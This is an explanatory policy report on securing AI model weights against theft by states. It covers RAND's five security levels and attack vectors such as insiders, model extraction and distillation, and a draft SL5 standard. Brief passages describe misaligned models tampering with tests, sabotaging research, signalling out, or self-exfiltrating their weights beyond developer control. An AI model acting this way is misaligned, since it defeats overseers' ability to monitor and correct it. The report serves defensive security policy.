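# Model weight security as a US and UK government priority, 2023–2026

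## What model weights are and how their theft came to concern governments

Model weight security is the effort to stop people from copying the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model without permission. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that encode what a model can do, so copying them copies the model. Until about 2023, protecting them was mainly a business matter for the few companies that train the most capable systems. Since then, the US and UK governments have treated it as a national security issue, largely because they fear that a foreign state, especially China, will steal a model it could not soon build itself.

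### A file of numbers

Most of the models in question are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. To produce text, a program splits the user's words into tokens (whole words or pieces of them), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies them by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The final output is a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers sometimes reserve "weights" for the stored numbers used in multiplication and call those that are added "biases". The research organization RAND (2024), whose report on securing weights supplied much of the vocabulary of the policy debate, uses "weights" for both, as does nearly everyone else.

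A model's weights start as random values, which training then adjusts. A program takes a passage of text, compares the model's guess for the next token with the token that follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. When training ends, the developer has a file containing the final weights.

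The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion of them in 93 layers. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single disk drive. The leading American companies do not publish such figures for their best models, but RAND assumed that the weights of 2024's frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their time) also took up terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders, because a file that large is harder to copy or send out unnoticed.

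### What a thief saves

Few organizations can gather the computing power, data and know-how needed to build a frontier model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive single training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In that analysis, hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy almost none of it.

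Even these sums leave out most of what a developer spends to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research.

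Companies' total spending on computing has since grown much larger. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an account of the company's share prospectus. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure. These totals also cover the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much it costs to train one model. Together with Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, they indicate how much business depends on a few files that nobody else has.

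Someone who steals the file skips nearly all of this. According to RAND, a thief needs only two other things. One is the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together, which an expert might infer from the structure of the weights. The other is computing power for inference, or running the finished model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (RAND also gives this as $0.0065 "per word", but by its own ratio of four tokens to three words, the figure must be for a thousand words.) At that rate, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words.

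A thief still has to own or rent chips to run the model. Holding a 1.4-terabyte file in memory takes eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Denain and Wu assume that chips of this class cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so eighteen would cost $27 to $54 an hour, not counting any needed for working memory. A medium-sized company could afford that, and an intelligence service could easily. Recent designs also reduce computation by using only some of the weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Serving millions of people at once takes many more chips, and a country short of advanced chips would be constrained whether it had stolen the model or trained it.

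### Why nobody can take a theft back

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it has no way to act on the copy. Its request filters, the staff who look for abuse and its power to close accounts work only on its own service. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is copied with the weights, but whoever holds them can weaken or remove it with further training. RAND therefore judged abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" to be "eminently feasible" for anyone with the weights. It counted one case, or two on a looser reading, in which a model that ranked among the best of its day had leaked and could not be recalled.

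A stolen model loses its advantage as models that anyone can download catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If that gap holds, stealing a model already on the market gives the thief a lead of a few months over people who wait for a downloadable equivalent. The lead is longer if the developer has not yet released the model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece from the months before July 2025, therefore treats unreleased models as the most valuable to steal.

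### Misuse, publication, distillation and stolen ideas

Public debate often conflates weight theft with other ways a model's abilities spread, but a measure against one may do nothing about the others.

A person who misuses a model through a legitimate account, for instance to write malicious code, has no access to the weights. The requests go to the developer's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. The developer can log or refuse the requests, close the account or withdraw the model. RAND's report excluded such misuse, along with attempts to tamper with a model or take it offline.

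When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them. In RAND's view, guarding particular copies of an open-weight model has no further value once it is released. Publication is as permanent in its effect as theft, but a developer can first test the model with publication in mind and decide against releasing it, whereas a thief chooses which model to take and when.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers do it openly with their own systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used it to pass reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to smaller ones. A competitor can do the same through ordinary accounts by sending a model many questions and training on the answers. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. The result is a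 different model with some of the original's abilities, and the competitor still has to pay for training it. Because the weights never leave the developer's servers, securing the file that holds them does not prevent distillation. Someone who had stolen the weights could also distill from them without the developer monitoring the traffic.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, are held in code, documents and people's heads. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend. An architecture is small enough to leave a building "in the mind of an engineer", and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs. Weights are bulky, and most staff can use a model without being able to copy the whole file.

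The ideas behind a model may be worth more money than its weights, though. If nine-tenths of research computing goes to finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can skip much of that work and pay mainly for its own training run. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore devote a larger share of their computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6 percent against OpenAI's 9.6 percent. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, fits poorly at 12.3 percent, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from only three companies inconclusive. Stolen weights provide all of today's model but only some of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

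### From trade secret to state concern

RAND observes that companies always had a commercial reason to protect their models, and that more dangerous models would make their theft a risk to the wider public too. This public risk was at first a forecast. Sella Nevo, a co-author of the RAND work, told VentureBeat that it seemed "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years, and gave help with biological weapons as an example. The Cipher Brief's piece describes more specifically how China could use a stolen internal model: to strengthen military and hacking operations, speed up AI research, and distill smaller, cheaper models despite American limits on chip exports. These uses suggest a motive for theft but are not evidence that anyone has attempted it.

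The US government has paid attention to the theft of model weights under both parties, although its tone has changed. Donald Trump began his second term by telling officials to end the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced AI. In June 2026 he then signed two directives within four days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the first, an executive order, "a marked change" from a largely hands-off approach, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more "custodial" stance in the two directives. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the second, a memorandum, as partly an attempt to harden AI systems against foreign theft. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls outdated. The fact sheet also offers companies new partnerships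 to secure American AI.

Several organizations appear throughout this report. RAND, a nonprofit based in California, devised the five security levels that many later proposals use to grade a developer's defences. The AI Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA) protects AI systems from foreign threats. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes the center the channel for partnerships with willing companies, including partnerships against distillation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that NIST had earlier agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to their major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)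 researches and tests frontier AI for the British government. The UK National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organizations on defending their systems against attack.

### Misaligned models and the two questions

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. NSPM-11 uses "steerability" for the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability" for the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Developers have failed to steer a misaligned model, and the danger is greatest when they cannot control it either. If a model copied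 its own weights out of its developer's control, which is called self-exfiltration, the developer could no longer monitor or correct that copy, just as it cannot recall a stolen model.

The policy debate therefore centers on whether developers and governments can keep states from stealing the weights of frontier models, and whether the work this takes also reduces the danger from misaligned AI. Stopping theft by states would not necessarily reduce that danger. A spy and a misaligned model might both try to move the weights out over the same network, but the spy usually has to break in, while the model is already inside, often with legitimate access to the developer's systems. A misaligned model could also do harm while its weights stay where they are.

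### Timeline

- **July 2023:** Seven American AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, among them to protect unreleased weights.
- **Autumn 2023:** RAND publishes its interim report on securing model weights.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, produces the Bletchley Declaration.
- **30 May 2024:** A newsletter, RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), announces the full report.
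- **20 January 2025:** Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as US president.
- **February 2025:** The British government renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **July 2025:** The White House releases its AI Action Plan.
- **December 2025:** The annual US defence act becomes law, with provisions on AI security.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security.
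- **5 June 2026:** The White House issues NSPM-11, on AI in the national security enterprise.

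## RAND's five security levels

A company that keeps out amateur hackers may still lose its weights to an intelligence service, so calling a model "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the full RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024), therefore defined five classes of attacker and a matching level of defence for each. A draft standard for the highest level followed in 2026.

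### How RAND built the framework

The report's main source was a set of interviews with 32 experts, although its conclusion gives the total as 31. Six were government national security staff who specialize in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two were specialists in insider threats. The other eighteen, more than half of the total, worked or had worked for frontier AI developers: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff, and four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such organizations. These eighteen knew what was practical, but some of them would also be affected by the expense and inconvenience of new security measures.

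With the experts' help, the authors first defined the classes of attacker. They then listed attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

*Securing AI Model Weights* gives each attack vector a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only the security that every such company can easily get. For attacks that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant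 hardware, the target is assumed to have that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft needs further steps.

The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and argued over them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as true averages. RAND disregarded opinions that documented cases contradicted.

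RAND then used the scores to help assign defences to levels. A defence against a vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For example, reading secrets from a computer's electrical or radio emissions scores 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and 2 for the fourth, so protection against it begins at the fourth level. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds with the experts, mainly to account for how defences interact and to add backup layers.

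This rule is coarse in treating a score of 1 as "infeasible". An attack with a 10 percent chance of success scores 1, yet ten independent attempts at those odds have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its rule applies only to single attempts.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They describe operations rather than organizations, so the same state can run a routine operation at OC4 and a top-priority one at OC5. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The table's figures for people, time and money are rough upper bounds for a single operation. The last column, counted from RAND's scores, gives the number of vectors on which each class scores above 1.

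| Class | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Feasible vectors, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | 10 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | 15 |
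| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | 29 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | 37 |
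| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in the same range of fields, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state resources | 38 |

OC3 is the most varied class, covering criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled researchers acting alone. RAND grouped them because defending against them costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

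The number of feasible attack vectors nearly doubles between OC2 and OC3, both of which cover only non-state attackers. OC4 adds eight more, including planting a spy as a job applicant, hiding deliberate flaws in security products and breaking in with weapons. OC5 adds only military takeover. The report's summary puts the number of vectors beyond the reach of non-state attackers at "about a dozen", but the scores support nine. OC5 attackers differ from OC4 attackers mainly in how likely they are to succeed, with the top score on 20 vectors compared with nine for OC4. RAND believes the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5.

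### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND sorts the vectors into nine categories. Four of these, with fifteen vectors between them, cover conventional hacking. An attacker may run unauthorized code, usually by exploiting a software flaw. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix came out. An attacker may also compromise existing credentials, as in 2022, when someone used targeted phishing messages to get into Uber. A third category is undermining the access control system. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. The fourth is bypassing the main security system by finding a forgotten or badly protected copy of the data. A thief stole a laptop on which an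 employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million people. An AI developer could have a similar problem if a researcher copied the weights for an experiment and never deleted the copy.

A fifth category contains five attack vectors specific to AI. Developers build models with large amounts of new, fast-changing software, and attackers once put a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI tools. Attackers may also trick a model that can run code into running theirs. The two remaining vectors, distillation and model extraction, both use the model's answers. Model extraction means calculating the weights from those answers. Researchers have used ordinary access to several OpenAI models to extract one component of each, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. This table is a small part of a model, and experts' opinions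 on extracting the rest ranged from very easy to obviously impossible.

The other eighteen vectors lie at least partly outside conventional hacking. One category, nontrivial access to data or networks, includes wiretapping, intercepting leaked emissions and attacking air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had reached such networks on USB devices over fifteen years. One expert told RAND that isolated government networks for classified material make unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year.

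RAND lists seven vectors under unauthorized physical access to systems, the most of any category. They range from leaving a doctored device for staff to plug in to military takeover. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Supply chain attacks reach an organization through its suppliers. For instance, the attackers who stole customer data from the retailer Target started with its heating and ventilation contractor. (RAND lists this case under stolen credentials, as the categories overlap.) The last category, human intelligence, includes bribing or blackmailing employees and getting an accomplice hired.

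RAND concludes that a strong defence in one category doesn't make up for a weak one in another. For example, a developer with excellent software security may still employ someone who could be bribed to steal the weights.

### What each level adds

Each security level has a definition, which names the attackers a system should withstand, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND estimates are needed to withstand them. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the lower levels.

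An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1). The organization encrypts the weights as best it can, logs access to them, gives people only the permissions their jobs require and asks for proof of identity beyond a password. It gets many of these protections by using modern devices and a commercial cloud provider. RAND advises against building security products in-house at this level because they are more likely to create flaws than to remove them.

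An SL2 system can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2), meaning attacks of moderate effort or without a particular target. The organization applies the best current industry practice everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, tracks the copies on its network, and logs every sensitive interaction with them. Outside reviewers examine its security, and it offers rewards for reporting flaws. The SL2 benchmark does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level.

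An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3). Its designers assume that the attacker already has some access, or knows the system better than they do, so they reduce the number of places where an attack could begin. The organization moves the weights to dedicated machines and lets authorized staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. More than one person must approve sensitive actions. The organization also runs an insider threat program, plants decoys for intruders, and pays an elite outside team to attack the system with access to its designs and code. An attacker should have to defeat two independent layers of security.

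An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). At critical points, the organization relies on specialized hardware instead of software or general-purpose hardware. It isolates the storage of the weights and uses hardware to limit outgoing data. It also uses confidential computing, in which a chip shields data from the rest of the machine even while processing it. Staff may not bring unauthorized devices near the weights, and the organization occasionally tests staff integrity. It also vets its investors and regularly tests its defenses by trying to steal its own weights. Since a state may know of many software flaws that defenders have not discovered, RAND asks for four independent layers of security. It warns that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3.

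RAND defines SL5 more cautiously. Such a system could plausibly stop most of the most capable states' top-priority operations (OC5), but could not be counted on to do so. Except when serving customers, the organization keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, and nobody gets near them unsupervised. It makes its own software and hardware or gets them from extremely reliable sources. Its protections match those the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair a critical system, even if this prolongs an outage. The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight.

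In 2024, RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that putting all the SL5 measures in place would "likely require assistance from the national security community". The main technical obstacle is that customers reach models over the internet. RAND did not believe that existing products and standard practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It recommended developing hardware that would hold the weights and let only queries and answers through.

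RAND gave only a rough idea of how long SL5 would take. It wrote in its conclusion that some of the work "may require years", and in its summary it gave five years as an example of the time needed to develop and deploy critical measures against the most capable attackers, which would mean about 2029. RAND gave no separate estimate for SL4, and its chapter on the levels does not suggest that SL4 depends on government help. But SL4 calls for testers with experience of intelligence agencies, and for confidential computing, which was not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach the top level.

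RAND named eight urgent priorities that frontier developers had not yet fully carried out, most of them feasible within about a year. It recommended that developers write a security plan focused on preventing theft of the weights, move all copies to a few monitored systems, let fewer people access the weights, harden the interfaces to the model, start insider threat programs, add independent layers of defence, hire outsiders to test their security by attacking it, and adopt confidential computing. Most of these measures belong to the SL3 benchmark, so RAND was in effect urging companies to prepare for criminals and insiders first.

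### Why limits on outgoing data matter

The large size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender most when the developer also limits how fast data can leave the network. The minimum time to steal a file is its size divided by the connection speed. At 1 gigabit per second, a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes about 4.4 hours to copy out, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days, which gives the developer far longer to notice the theft and cut the connection. If hardware enforces the limit, even a thief who controls every computer inside the network can't raise it.

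Text needs much less capacity. A token is about four or five bytes, so 10 megabits per second can carry more than 250,000 tokens of answers every second. To make the theft take a year, the developer would have to lower the limit to about half a megabit per second, which would still allow about 14,000 tokens a second. That might be plenty for a research group, but a public service with millions of users could need far more, and images and video take up more space than text.

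RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to that work. Much depends on what the system is for, since a developer can limit an internal research model much more strictly than a popular product.

The calculation also assumes that the thief takes the full-size file. If the developer stores each weight in two bytes, an intruder might compress the weights to half a byte each before sending them out, with some loss of quality. This would shrink the file from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time from 18.5 days to 4.6. A developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. A network limit also would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, or from sending out a small secret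 such as a 32-byte encryption key, which would unlock an encrypted copy of the weights that the thief had obtained elsewhere.

### Where the experts disagreed

Encryption keys are also why experts disagreed about side channels, the unintended signals a computer gives off through its power use, radio emissions, sound or timing. Many considered it infeasible to leak a whole model this way because these signals carry so little data, but a key is much smaller and so easier to steal. RAND settled on a score of 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, though opinions varied widely.

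The experts disagreed just as much about whether some attackers hold dozens of "zero-days", software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND cites market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million apiece, and an earlier RAND study found that a typical zero-day stays hidden from outsiders for five years after its discovery. RAND also points to a Chinese law that requires people to report newly found flaws to the state before they tell the company responsible. An attacker with two zero-days might get past a firewall and then run into a monitoring system, while one with fifty could also disable the monitoring and several further layers. People who believe that states hold such stocks are therefore more likely to think eight layers of security are worth the expense.

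The experts generally agreed about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3, but disagreed about physical, human and supply-chain attacks and about OC4 and OC5. They largely accepted the defences in the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks and wanted small changes to those in SL3. Views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 benchmark was already enough against every attacker to thinking no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also disagreed over how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought restricting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

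Expert agreement was thus weakest on the levels that matter most for theft by states. Nearly all the experts agreed on the danger from insiders, the need for modern, well-run basic security infrastructure, and confidential computing as the next strategic step.

### What the scores leave out

Nevo and colleagues say the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and they expect to correct them over time. They also think the scores may understate the threat. Many of the national security experts they consulted said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, so a list based on known cases will miss some methods. The researchers also scored each attack vector separately, but a real operation combines several. Finally, they assumed the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect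 its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against it.

The levels are also limited as a measure of safety because the scores estimate how often attacks succeed against an average company with SL1 security, not against one that has implemented the SL3 or SL4 benchmark. The claim that an SL4 system can "likely thwart" most state operations rests on the experts' judgment that the listed measures are sufficient, and their judgments about SL4 conflicted.

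Some scores are probably out of date as well, because RAND defined its weaker attackers by their expertise and budget, and AI has changed what a small budget can buy. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance gained no statistically significant advantage on a set of hacking challenges and almost never solved the harder ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a retest in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. These challenges are self-contained exercises, and a company with working defences is harder to break into, but a person with $1,000 and little training can now attempt things that the 2024 scores assigned only to OC2 or above.

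### A draft standard for SL5

RAND described what an SL5 system should achieve and gave a preliminary list of measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn that description into specifications that engineers and builders can follow. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted online in May. Its six authors work in the SL5 Task Force, which dates from March 2025. Lisa Thiergart directs the task force at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, according to the Foresight Institute's short profile *Lisa Thiergart*.

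About 100 specialists took part in the technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-center operators. The authors thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. At least three of those thanked had also advised RAND, so the draft builds on RAND's view of the threat rather than checking it independently.

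The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Since nobody can build a shielded facility or design a new chip in six months, the draft covers only measures that need years of preparation. The draft is a set of additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls that many organizations with high security needs already use.

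They have OC5 operations in mind and want to protect more than weights. Their list also includes research and software that would help a rival build a similar model (the subject of a separate RAND report in 2026), the data that go into a model, and the outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. They imagine the typical user as a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model is worth more used internally than sold. Their network therefore has no public-facing systems, which lets them set aside the problem that, in RAND's view, made SL5 impossible. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need a separate copy outside the network, and thieves would naturally target that copy.

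The SL5 network has no outside connections, but it can link several sites over encrypted lines. Each line has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw. Inside the network, "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and staff cannot write and run programs there interactively. AI models that carry out research can run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

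Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits the rate of outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues regard this limit as the last line of defence, which holds even if nobody detects the theft. They acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and suggest reducing those outputs, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. They give no figure for the limit, which each organization must set for its own models.

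The limit conflicts with training one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange updates. If the updates are as large as a 2-terabyte model, sending them once a day takes about 185 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could also copy the model out in a day. The draft therefore requires staff to move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that this might make distributed training infeasible and asks for ideas.

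The requirements for buildings draw on the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive material. The protected areas generally have no windows and allow no wireless devices. People always enter in pairs, through two interlocking doors. The racks that process protected models need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion, because a spy might read those signals or a model might use them to communicate.

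AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. The chip itself must control which memory the computer can read, encrypt what it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. According to the paper, chips on the market fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for instance, relies on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Buyers have to negotiate such features with manufacturers years in advance.

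The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights. All of them fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. Two people must authorize certain operations on protected models. The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is good enough against OC5 and suggests that companies may need government contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers, much as RAND expected in 2024.

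The company must also hold all incoming data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks, such as training examples that plant a secret weakness in a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* states that even the best available methods for this are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that a full solution depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

The draft leaves much else for later versions. It omits most of the ordinary controls that SL5 also needs, and a future revision will map its requirements to the Defense Department's existing baseline for classified systems. It counts misaligned models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat. The team believes that defences against states largely cover this threat, and has postponed any measures aimed specifically at such models. The draft also does not settle whether suitable chips will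 arrive in time, how to screen foreign employees, or how closely a company may monitor its staff under the laws of states such as California. Each company would certify its own buildings, and the draft leaves open how much assurance that gives compared with government accreditation. The team has started to build prototypes of SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a co-author.

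## The case for government action against theft by states

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a leading state's spies. Other writers argue more broadly that companies will not spend enough on protecting their weights and could not stop a determined state even if they did. They conclude that governments must start helping years before anyone can prove a theft.

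Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that AI companies measured their security against "random tech startups" while claiming to build something of decisive military importance. He argued that trillions of dollars of investment would be wasted if China could take the weights or the key methods. In March 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, told the White House that the industry's low spending on security was "a clear market failure". It later published Nevo's plan for a national sprint to SL5. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in August 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) called for binding rules on the riskiest models. On 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026)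 addressed the president directly in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the security of frontier developers is a national responsibility and "not a private business decision".

### Why companies would spend too little

A company choosing its security budget weighs the cost against its own potential losses. Suppose that a theft would cost a developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $100 million security program would lower the chance of theft by two percentage points. On average, the program would save the developer only $40 million, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it, even though society as a whole would save $440 million. These figures are invented, but economists expect companies to spend too little on prevention wherever much of the damage falls on outsiders (an externality).

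Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war. The developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Developers do have a strong reason to prevent the theft of weights by someone who would pass the model to a commercial rival, because they would lose customers. They have the weakest incentive to prevent the kind of theft that most worries governments, in which an intelligence service secretly runs the model to help its hackers, because it takes no customers away.

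A developer that spends heavily on security, or accepts slower work to improve it, may fall behind competitors that do neither. A rule that applied to all American developers would remove that disadvantage against American competitors, but not against Chinese companies.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), also gives the opposing view. Developers already have valuable property and reputations to protect, and many have the money and expertise to do it. Several have published plans to strengthen security as their models become more capable. Mitch and colleagues reply that these plans are not legally binding and differ in which controls they promise and when those controls apply. Nevo also objects that Google DeepMind's plan at the time called for only SL2, which does not cover insiders or organized criminals, for a model that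 could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, though a company may do more than its plan promises.

### What only a state can supply

Even a company willing to pay for all the security it needs has no power to intercept a foreign agency's communications, issue security clearances or search classified records for a job applicant's contacts. Nevo thinks better screening may also require exceptions to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear plant workers offer a precedent.

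Governments can also test defences more realistically than commercial firms can. According to Mitch and colleagues, firms that break into clients' systems to find weaknesses typically work for two to three months. A team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) spent eight months attacking one federal agency, imitating a sophisticated state attacker. Some military teams also use classified intelligence about how China and Russia operate. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insider credentials.

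Some weaknesses are also outside any one developer's control. Arnold cites *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the firm Gladstone AI, on data centers' dependence on Chinese parts and on attacks that could disable a data center for less than $20,000. Gladstone AI believes the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" already penetrated all American frontier developers. The case for government help does not depend on that claim, since a developer that has not been penetrated could still be unable to keep a state out.

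Some companies have asked for government help. Anthropic, for example, has requested faster clearances for industry staff and federal standards for confidential computing. Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence sharing, so they need less of this help than younger companies do. Governments have powers and experience that companies lack, but they also make mistakes, such as accidentally connecting isolated classified networks to the internet, so giving them responsibility for the problem would not necessarily solve it.

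### Why waiting for proof could be too late

Nevo argues that the United States would be years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University that favours mostly light measures, agrees that even developing the option of such protection could take years, because many untrusted users have access to the models. Arnold writes that secure sites and supply chains take years to build, while major advances in AI come months apart.

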